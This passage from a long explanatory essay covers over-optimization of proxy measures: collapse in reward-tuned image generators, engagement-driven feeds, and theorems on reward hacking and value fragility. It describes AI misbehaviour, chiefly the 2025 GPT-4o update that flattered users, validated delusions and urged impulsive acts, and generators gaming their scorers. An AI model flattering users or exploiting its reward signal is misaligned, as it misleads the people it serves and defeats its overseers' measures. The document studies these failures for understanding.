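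Chen and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, call the loss of variety *Preference Mode Collapse* and blame biases in the scorer. The scorer, HPS-v2.1, tends to give high scores to smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, the model responded to a prompt for minimalism with an oily, overworked image that still scored well. When the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt and rescored the same picture, its score fell.

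Biased scoring probably doesn't fully explain the sameness. The objective averages the scores of single pictures, so even with a perfect scorer, a model would do best by drawing the same top-scoring picture every time it got a given prompt. But a perfect scorer would give a low score to a young woman's face when the prompt described an old man. Sameness across different prompts is therefore better evidence of errors in the scorer than sameness within one prompt.

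### Penalizing distance from the original model

The usual remedy is to make the model pay for changing:

objective = average score − β × KL(tuned model, original model)

The KL divergence, which also appears in Brielmann and Dayan's theory, here measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The number β sets the size of the penalty. He and colleagues give the solution:

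new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose the original model draws one picture in a thousand in a glossy style, and that this style scores 0.06 higher than the others.

| β | Share of glossy pictures after tuning |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 29% |
| 0.005 | 99% |

The glossy style stays rare if the penalty is strong and takes over if it is weak. But the formula contains only a picture's old probability and its score, so the penalty would hold glossy pictures back just as much if they really were better.

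Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report that the penalty mainly delays the failure. Scores rise more slowly with it, but once runs with and without it reach similar scores, their pictures have similar faults, such as repeated styles and colors. They judged this by looking at the pictures and did not measure the similarity.

Two models with the same score can still differ greatly if they were tuned differently. Kang and colleagues compared methods that could use only a limited number of LAION scores. Both methods below train their own stand-in for the scorer and use a penalty.

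| Method | LAION score | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 |
| Kang and colleagues' method | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

Their method gives less weight to the early drawing steps, when the picture is mostly noise and its final score is hard to estimate. It also stores earlier pictures and continues to learn from them. This result is compatible with what Liang and colleagues saw, because they compared tuning with and without a penalty, while Kang and colleagues compared two penalized methods that learn in different ways.

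### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

A penalty on every picture also slows down good changes. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, tries to penalize only the pictures whose scores look wrong:

1. For each picture in a batch, it calculates the share of the other pictures that this one beats on the main score.
2. It calculates the same share on two other scorers, the LAION predictor and ImageReward.
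3. If a picture ranks much higher on the main score than on the other two, the main score is suspect. The penalty applies to roughly the most suspect 10 percent.
4. From time to time, the program replaces the original model in the penalty with a recent version of the tuned one.

GARDO also adds a diversity bonus. It multiplies a picture's advantage by its distance from the most similar picture in the group, but only if the advantage is positive. Otherwise the model could gain by drawing bad but unusual pictures.

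He and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One of their main experiments raised the GenEval score, and another rewarded legible text in the picture. None of the main experiments maximized a taste scorer, but the measures used to evaluate the results included HPSv3, a newer preference scorer. The table shows the GenEval experiment after 2,000 steps.

| Tuning | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
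|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty protected quality and variety, but the model reached only 0.81 on the target. GARDO matched the unpenalized run's target score with much less damage, so its advantage can't come from stopping early. Its HPSv3 score was still a little lower than before tuning.

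Some of the other evidence for GARDO is weaker than it looks. He and colleagues list the LAION predictor and ImageReward among their "unseen" judges, but those two scorers had already helped decide which pictures to penalize. The diversity bonus also rewards almost the same quantity that the last column measures. Because of the fourth step, the penalty no longer ties the model to the original, so the model can drift any distance from it if training lasts long enough. In the text experiment, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the share of correct text from 0.92 to 0.96, but the other scores got slightly worse. HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03.

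### Using several scorers, or correcting one

A picture that exploits a flaw in one scorer may do badly on another. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with an objective that combined HPS-v2.1 with the ordinary CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Range of art styles | Variety of light and color |
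|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO, one scorer | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, two scorers | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
| Chen and colleagues' method, one scorer | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Adding the second scorer restored most of the lost variety. It also cut the gain in HPS-v2.1 from 0.057 to 0.033, so some of the variety may have returned because training optimized less strongly for the first scorer.

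Liang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. When they tuned a model on GenEval alone, it drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding a preference scorer brought back richer scenes and made the failure milder and later. With enough training, the model could still come to rely on shortcuts, and the researchers recommend stopping early.

In the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues instead correct the scorer itself. They first learn a fixed shift in the direction of the prompt's arrow, then tune the generator on the shifted score. The tuned generator reached the same HPS-v2.1 score as Flow-GRPO with two scorers, but covered nearly twice the range of art styles, and a wider range than untuned FLUX.

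The researchers present the shift as a correction of the scorer's bias, but they find it without new human judgments, by looking for the shift that gives the untuned model's pictures the highest scores. The method may therefore work partly by rewarding pictures like the original model's, much as a penalty would. The tuning was also short, at 20 steps compared with 300 for Flow-GRPO, although a step is not equivalent in the two methods.

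### Changing only the starting noise

Another way to protect a generator is to leave it unchanged. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, train a second network to slightly change the random noise before the generator turns it into a picture. The program then rescales the noise to its original overall size so that it still resembles the noise the generator learned to work with.

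They tested this on SDXL-Turbo, which can draw a picture in a single step, using 100 new prompts and eight samples of noise for each. Training the second network to raise the LAION score preserved 99.2 percent of the generator's diversity as measured by LPIPS, and 99.7 percent on another measure. Training it to raise ImageReward instead increased diversity by about 5 percent on both measures. Optimizing for any one of three scorers also raised the scores from the other two. That suggests the pictures really improved, though the scorers could share some biases.

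The LAION score rose only from 6.117 to 6.180, an increase of 0.06. DRaFT had raised it by 1.82 in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, about 29 times as much, though the comparison is rough because the generators and prompts were different. On another set of prompts, Kim and colleagues made a larger gain, from an average of 5.34 to 5.95, by drawing 50 pictures from corrected noise and keeping the one with the highest score. The figure of 99.2 percent applies to the single correction, not to this search.

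### Optimizing taste only in the middle

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, divide the drawing process into three stages. In the first, when the picture is mostly noise, they reward the model for moving away from the noise. In the second, when shapes appear, they reward a high taste score and some exploration. In the third, when only details remain, they reward staying close to what the original model would have drawn. They reason that the last steps can't improve the composition much but can add small details that exploit the scorer.

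For their main comparison, Yan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until its LAION score rose from 5.51 to about 6.0. Their own method had an LPIPS diversity of 0.653, slightly above the untuned model's 0.646, while diversity fell to 0.601 with DDPO and 0.517 with TDPO. But three of the six rival methods stayed within 1 percent of the untuned model's diversity, so keeping diversity at a score of 6.0 isn't a very demanding test.

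Yan and colleagues also compared the methods at higher LAION scores. Their method was largely robust below a score of 7 and then declined slightly, but it still outperformed the others. This is encouraging because DDPO and DRaFT had both declined substantially by about that score in experiments by Lee and colleagues. The late decline, which Yan and colleagues call "inevitable over-optimization," suggests that their method delays over-optimization but does not prevent it.

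### Reaching high scores with less damage

Lee and colleagues' results are the best evidence that some remedies do more than search less far. If that were all any remedy did, all methods would lose about the same amount at the same score. Besides DDPO and DRaFT, Lee and colleagues tested DAS, an existing method that leaves the generator unchanged. DAS develops several candidate pictures at once and, at intermediate steps, continues mainly with those that seem likely to score well.

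The paper's own method, DAV, alternates between searching in a similar way for varied, high-scoring pictures and training the generator to imitate everything the search found. The usual tuning methods tend to make a generator concentrate on one successful kind of picture, whereas imitation pushes it to cover all the kinds in its examples.

| Method | LAION score | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
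| Untuned model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV with a penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV, with further search for each picture | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

DRaFT and DAS reached the same score, but DAS lost no diversity. DAV scored much higher and still kept more diversity than DRaFT, and its ImageReward stayed at about the level of the untuned model. So the damage depends on how a method searches as well as how high it scores.

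The best of these results still leave some doubt. DAV lost nearly a fifth of the original diversity. DAS kept all of it but has to repeat a computationally intensive search for every new picture. All the prompts were about animals, which are easy to recognize, and the evidence that the pictures still matched the prompts comes from other neural networks.

### Who judges the pictures

In most of these comparisons, one learned scorer sets the goal and others judge the result. This can catch a model that exploits a flaw peculiar to one scorer. It can't catch faults that all the scorers miss, and the judges sometimes disagree. After Flow-GRPO tuned FLUX on HPS-v2.1, these were the verdicts in Chen and colleagues' tests:

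| Judge | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 |
| Q-Align, a scorer of visual quality | 4.922 | 4.969 |
| An aesthetic predictor | 6.417 | 5.888 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 |

A researcher using only the first two judges would have concluded that the tuning worked. None of the four judges measures variety, since each rates one picture at a time.

Chen and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people chose the best pictures from five models for 100 prompts. They chose the researchers' own method 48.2 percent of the time overall, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. They chose it most often for preserving detail, at 61.7 percent, and much less often for natural color, at 29.0 percent.

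In a second study, 20 people chose the model that best delivered the variety the prompts had asked for.

| Model | Chosen for style | Chosen for light and color |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untuned | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Flow-GRPO | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 37.3% | 33.7% |

People therefore noticed the collapse too, so it isn't just an artifact of measuring diversity with neural networks. Yan and colleagues also found that people usually preferred pictures made with the team's method to those from two untuned generators and two tuned ones. The tuning in that study used PickScore, another preference scorer, so the ratings don't test the claim about LAION scores below 7.

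In all three studies, the researchers tested methods they had invented themselves. In their second study, Chen and colleagues asked about variety, not about which pictures people would enjoy living with. A more informative experiment would show people pictures from successive stages of the same tuning run, without telling them the scores. It could find the point at which people begin to like the pictures less even though the score keeps rising.

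## Deployed services that maximize signs of enjoyment

The researchers who tuned image generators tested their results on panels of about 20 people. Companies that run streaming apps and social networks can observe hundreds of millions of users, but they rarely know whether those users are enjoying themselves. They therefore maximize *engagement*, meaning things they can count, such as clicks, replies, listening time and return visits.

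Engagement also brings in money. If a service that maximizes engagement leaves people worse off, the cause may be that enjoyment is too hard to measure, or that the company was aiming at something else. Researchers usually can't tell which from the service's data alone. They can isolate the first explanation with a mathematical model that assumes the company only wants its users to be happy.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

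*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips, which the host then refills. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. The user's reflective self gets a value v from each item until it has had enough. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may still reach for the next item, with probability p each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. On average,

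items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
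| 95% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 29 items and leave the user 9 points worse off. In the model, people know how their visits turn out on average, so this user stays away. The company sees usage climb steadily and then collapse, much as some of an app's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes usage always leaves the user with zero satisfaction. This is because slightly more moreish content makes visits longer as long as they still give the user some satisfaction. In this example, the maximum is 20 items, at p = 10/11. If the company had instead made the content interesting for longer, with q = 0.95 and no moreishness, visits would also last 20 items, but satisfaction would be 20. The company can't tell from the length of visits which of these has happened.

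Moreish content can also be better content. If v rises with moreishness, as 2 + 0.4p, satisfaction grows from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 50 percent, and then falls. Maximizing usage still reduces satisfaction to zero.

The model describes the same gap between wanting and liking that Berridge found in rats. It proves that good intentions don't guarantee good results, but experiments would have to show whether real services behave this way.

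### Podcasts on Spotify

In the spring of 2019, Spotify tested podcast recommendations on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) reports the results. For two weeks, everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. One group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. The other group saw podcasts that a neural network predicted they would follow, based on the music they listened to. The only aim was to get people to listen to more podcasts.

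| Measure | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per user | +28.9% |
| Users who streamed at least one | +36.3% |
| Variety of categories within one listener's podcasts | −11.5% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |

The first figure is an increase from about 8 streams per hundred users to about 10, which is smaller than it sounds. All of the gain came from new listeners. People who would have tried a podcast anyway had slightly fewer streams.

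Holtz and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of each person's listening across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. The 11.5 percent drop is only among people who listened to something, and personalization changed who those people were. But the researchers estimate a similar drop among people who would have listened with or without it. Among everyone in the experiment, average variety rose by 21 percent, because personalization led more people to listen and those who played nothing counted as having no variety.

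Unlike the diversity collapse in image generators, this change narrowed each person's listening while listeners grew less alike. It is unclear whether that is a loss, because the experiment didn't measure enjoyment. A fan of true crime may be happiest listening to nothing else. Since so much of taste is private, a personal list should often suit people better than a list of hits. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings gave users substantial, though uneven, gains over a bestseller list. However, economists usually infer such gains from people's choices, so their estimates could miss a case like the potato chips.

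The effects on listening shrank quickly after the test ended, and some disappeared. Two weeks of recommendations apparently didn't change people's habits much, but the experiment can't show what years of recommendations would do.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X). One set was the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed, which Twitter built by predicting replies, retweets and other engagement. The other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

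The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
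| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets very slightly more. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet would be rated higher than a new one about 52 times in a hundred. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than showing the newest ones. Yet Twitter's own tests had found the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

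The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. But a newer study of 715 American users, by a team from Stanford and other institutions, had similar results. *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that X tended to show people posts that conflicted with their own values, and that these posts drew more replies. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, explains that the ranking learns from such reactions, which are fairly rare but strong. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the company had since cut recommendations of this material by a factor of about ten.

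An angry reply shows that a post held someone's attention, much as Goya's Saturn held the museum visitor's. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski tested whether toxic posts hold attention by randomly hiding them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People whose feeds were less toxic spent less time on these sites and saw fewer advertisements. A separate survey experiment suggests that this is because toxic posts make people curious. A company that removed such posts for its users' sake would lose money.

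We can't tell from people's opinions of ranked feeds whether the feeds serve them well. In a 2026 American poll, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred ranked ones. Among the heaviest users, 44 percent preferred ranked feeds and 38 percent preferred chronological ones. These people may use social media heavily because the ranking suits them, or heavy use may have changed what they like.

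### Feeds that change their users

A ranked feed can have lasting effects on people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave active American users a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. According to a summary by Nature Asia, switching the ranking off had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had only switched the ranking off, which may be why they found no political effects.

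Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking also teaches users which messages spread, and so gradually changes the posts available to everyone. If that is right, the newest tweets in Milli's comparison were already angrier than they would have been without the ranked feed, and the audit understates the feed's effect.

Even a well-meant campaign can have side effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommendation system learned from how users responded, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. A test that measured only immediate responses would have missed this.

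### The flattering ChatGPT update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI tunes its models much as researchers tune image generators, by combining reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company gave no measurements of how much each change contributed.

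OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply just after reading it, before they have acted on any advice in it.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their responses with other people's, a procedure called an *A/B test*. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

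The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, puts more weight on the company's goals. It reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success. One version, known internally as HH, won the A/B tests because people came back more often, although the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says it misjudged what users' approval meant, while the newspaper reports that it was also pursuing growth. Both explanations can be true, and either would produce the same flattery.

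OpenAI said that problems with a model's personality can now block a release even when the A/B tests look good. The company added tests for flattery to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.

The problem extends beyond one update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines ratings of conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, but experiments can make that comparison. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments about personal conflicts.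 People who had talked to a flattering chatbot were surer that they were right, less willing to apologize, and more likely to say that they would use the chatbot again.

### Asking people instead

Some services now ask users what they think and train a model to predict the answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites studies in which people's survey answers matched their preferences better than their behavior did. But very few people answer surveys.

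Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a change to how Facebook ranks short videos. Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. The viewers confirmed only 48.3 percent of the matches that Facebook's older rules had identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 percent. Facebook then ranked videos with high predicted ratings modestly higher and those with low predicted ratings lower.

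In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.8 percent, and engagement rose by 5.2 percent. This resembles the case in Kleinberg's model where better content raises both usage and satisfaction. But the predicted rating was only one input to the ranking, and the survey used to judge the result measured the same thing the model had learned to predict. The survey also measured interest, which people can feel without enjoying themselves.

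Another study from Meta shows how a commercial goal can determine which question a company asks. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions by how much the answers helped predict whether someone would return the next day.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behavior only | 78.0% |
| Behavior and "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
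| Behavior and how well the video matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| Behavior and how likely the user was to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

The researchers built their ranking signal on the last question. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03 percent, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent, so users probably benefited somewhat. Still, whether a video was worth someone's time is closer to what Kleinberg's reflective self cares about, and the answer did not improve Meta's predictions of whether that person would return. If a company chooses its measure of satisfaction by how well it predicts return visits, it is still maximizing return visits.

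A service that actually maximized stated preferences would have a different problem. Milli and colleagues simulated one by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed and made readers happier. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility in the tweets toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

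There may have been hardly any polite tweets from political opponents among the few available. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced the hostility without filling the feed with the reader's own side, but the researchers added the preference for civility themselves rather than deriving it from users' ratings.

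## Proofs and thought experiments about hard optimization

A social network can only rank posts that people have already written, and a tuned image generator mostly draws variations on pictures it could draw before tuning. A much stronger optimizer could design new kinds of experience, or new kinds of mind to have them. Nobody has tested a formula for beauty or enjoyment with an optimizer that strong, so the evidence consists of thought experiments about what the highest-scoring outcome would look like and theorems that hold only under stated assumptions.

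### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom. It would spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again." A second mind enjoys the feelings of discovery and love without discovering anything or loving anyone. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody conscious enjoys them. Yudkowsky calls value fragile because, in each case, one missing value makes all the others nearly worthless.

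*In Praise of Boredom* (2009), also by Yudkowsky, explains which kinds of repetition matter. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs when they see new evidence. But people do object to repetition between these extremes, such as playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if a few pixels change color each time. Yudkowsky suggests that something is novel if it teaches something that earlier insights don't cover. This is close to Schmidhuber's account of interest, but Yudkowsky treats novelty as one value among many.

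Yudkowsky argues that people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, whereas an optimizer explores only while it expects to find something better. He is answering the objection that any capable agent has to try new things to find good ones, so some novelty would return even if the formula left it out.

A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an agent will have T experiences. The quality of each new one is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can repeat any of them without getting tired of it. If it decides in advance to try n new experiences and then repeat the best, its expected total is

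n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1)

because new experiences have an average quality of 1/2 and the best of n has an average quality of n/(n + 1). The best choice of n is roughly the square root of 2T.

| Experiences in total | New ones the agent tries | Share that are new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 1 million | 1,413 | 0.14% |
| 1 trillion | 1.4 million | 0.00014% |

The longer the agent's future, the smaller the share of its experiences that are new. This assumes that a good experience stays good, which critics can dispute. If the world changed so much that old favorites became worthless after every 100 experiences, the agent would have to start again each time, and 13 percent of its experiences would be new however long its future. Competition with other agents might force such changes. But an optimizer without serious rivals could keep its surroundings constant, and any exploring it did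 would serve its own goal rather than human curiosity.

Other replies question whether people need novelty as much as Yudkowsky thinks. In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, one reader points out that some people happily play Mario Kart thousands of times. Another notes that interest in a repeated pleasure recovers over time, so strawberries eaten every six months may stay about as good. If that is typical, a program could please people indefinitely by rotating a fixed set of pleasures. Its formula would need a term for the time between repetitions, but not necessarily one for novelty.

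### Matter arranged for pleasure

If a formula counts only pleasure, an optimizer may have no use for human beings. Yudkowsky uses the word *orgasmium*, and others *hedonium*, for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose it produces 10 units of pleasure an hour, while a small circuit with no memory, language or senses produces 2 units an hour on 1 watt. Twenty such circuits use as much power as the brain and produce 40 units an hour. The optimizer would replace the person with the circuits. It would eliminate memory and friendship because they use energy that could produce more pleasure elsewhere, even though the formula doesn't penalize them.

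A hedonist may accept this outcome. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay saw no reason to avoid it once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine.

Even a convinced hedonist would need a correct theory of which circuits feel anything. With a wrong one, the machine could fill the universe with circuits that feel nothing, which the hedonist would consider worthless. Hedonists might also disagree about which pleasure is best. Carlsmith imagines one camp wanting "hedonium-1" and another wanting a slightly different "hedonium-2," and asks whether each would find the other's universe almost worthless.

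### When value is fragile

Carlsmith bases the general argument for fragility on the extremal form of Goodhart's law, which the red square illustrated. A slightly wrong measure agrees with true value only within some range. Once a very strong optimizer leaves that range, a top score on the measure gives no information about true value. The result should then be about as valuable as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to most people.

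Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, mainly because it doesn't explain when and why the agreement breaks down. It may also prove too much. People's values differ slightly too, so by the same reasoning almost anyone's ideal future would be worthless to everyone else. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better for others than that.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the claim in 2025, arguing that a superintelligence with alien preferences would have no reason to fill the future with flourishing people. The economist Robin Hanson questions this in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat changes in the values of humanity's other descendants as minor, although those values could also become very different from ours.

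How much a missing value matters depends on how it combines with the others. If ten values each contribute a tenth of the total, losing one reduces the total by a tenth, but if they are multiplied together, losing one reduces it to zero. Consciousness is plausibly a multiplier, since an experience that nobody has can't be enjoyable. It is less clear whether variety is one, because someone hearing a wonderful song for the thousandth time may still get something from it.

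It also matters whether the goal has an upper limit. A machine programmed to make as many good songs as possible has a reason to use the whole planet for recording studios, but it would have no such reason if its goal were to make one good song.

### Leaving something out of the formula

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens when a formula leaves out something people value. They make four main assumptions:

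- People always prefer more of each valued feature.
- The features compete for limited resources, so at the limit, more of one means less of another.
- The formula rises with every feature it includes, but leaves out at least one.
- The optimizer continues until it can't raise the score any further.

If the process settles on a final outcome, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the formula includes.

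Suppose a program plans someone's ten free hours. The person values both familiar pleasure (x hours) and something new (y hours), but the program's formula counts only x. The table compares two ways the person's true value might depend on x and y.

| Familiar pleasure (hours) | Something new (hours) | Value if it is √x + √y | Value if it is ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
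| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | Falls without limit |

In both cases, if the program starts from two hours of pleasure, it helps at first and then does harm. The final loss is about a quarter of the starting value with square roots, while the loss has no limit with logarithms.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be unlimited. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad, and the omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. If the formula includes only two of these four, no matter which, continued optimization eventually leaves things worse than at the start.

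Edgeworth's sum of pleasure fits the assumptions well, because pleasure competes with variety and friendship for time and energy. Engagement also fits well. Birkhoff's ratio doesn't fit, because it falls as complexity rises, and Moles's product doesn't fit because it peaks in the middle. Both have other degenerate optima, which this theorem doesn't predict. Learned scorers fit only partly, because they usually give features the wrong weight rather than omitting them completely, and the features of a picture don't always compete. For example, a picture can become more symmetrical without losing its color.

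### Formulas that nobody can game

A designer might want a simplified formula that is always safe to maximize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy *unhackable*, meaning that raising its expected score can never lower the expected true value.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows that some simplifications meet this standard. Suppose an owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A formula that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

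But the standard becomes far harder to meet if the robot can act at random. An invented example with three songs shows why.

| Choice | True enjoyment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Song A | 0 | 0 |
| Song B | 6 | 4 |
| Song C | 10 | 10 |
| A coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 |

The score ranks the three songs correctly. But it prefers the coin toss to Song B, which people would enjoy more on average.

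Skalse and colleagues prove that if the machine can use every possible mixture of strategies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the mixtures exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two scores them all equally. An expected score is a weighted average, so two scales rank every mixture the same way only if one is a straight-line conversion of the other, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratings of beauty or enjoyment almost certainly don't meet this condition, because nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 4 means as much as the step from 6 to 8.

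The result is less discouraging if the machine has a fixed, finite list of strategies. In that case, a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues, as corrected in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), guarantees that a useful unhackable proxy exists, apart from some special cases. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for a machine that is wrong about the world, but without the guarantee for finite lists. A machine with a perfect formula for enjoyment could therefore still go wrong if it tested its plans on an imperfect model of the listener.

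This definition of hacking is very strict, since it counts any reversal, however small. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a more practical one. They call a proxy hackable if it correlates with true value under some normal way of behaving, but maximizing it gives worse results than the normal behavior does. The song score isn't hackable by this definition, because its top choice is the best song. Color saturation is hackable, because people give its top choice, the red square, a 1, while the eight ordinary photographs average 4.9.

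### When a penalty for unusual behavior fails

The penalties used in image training discourage a program from moving far from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. Whether this works depends on how quickly high scores become rare.

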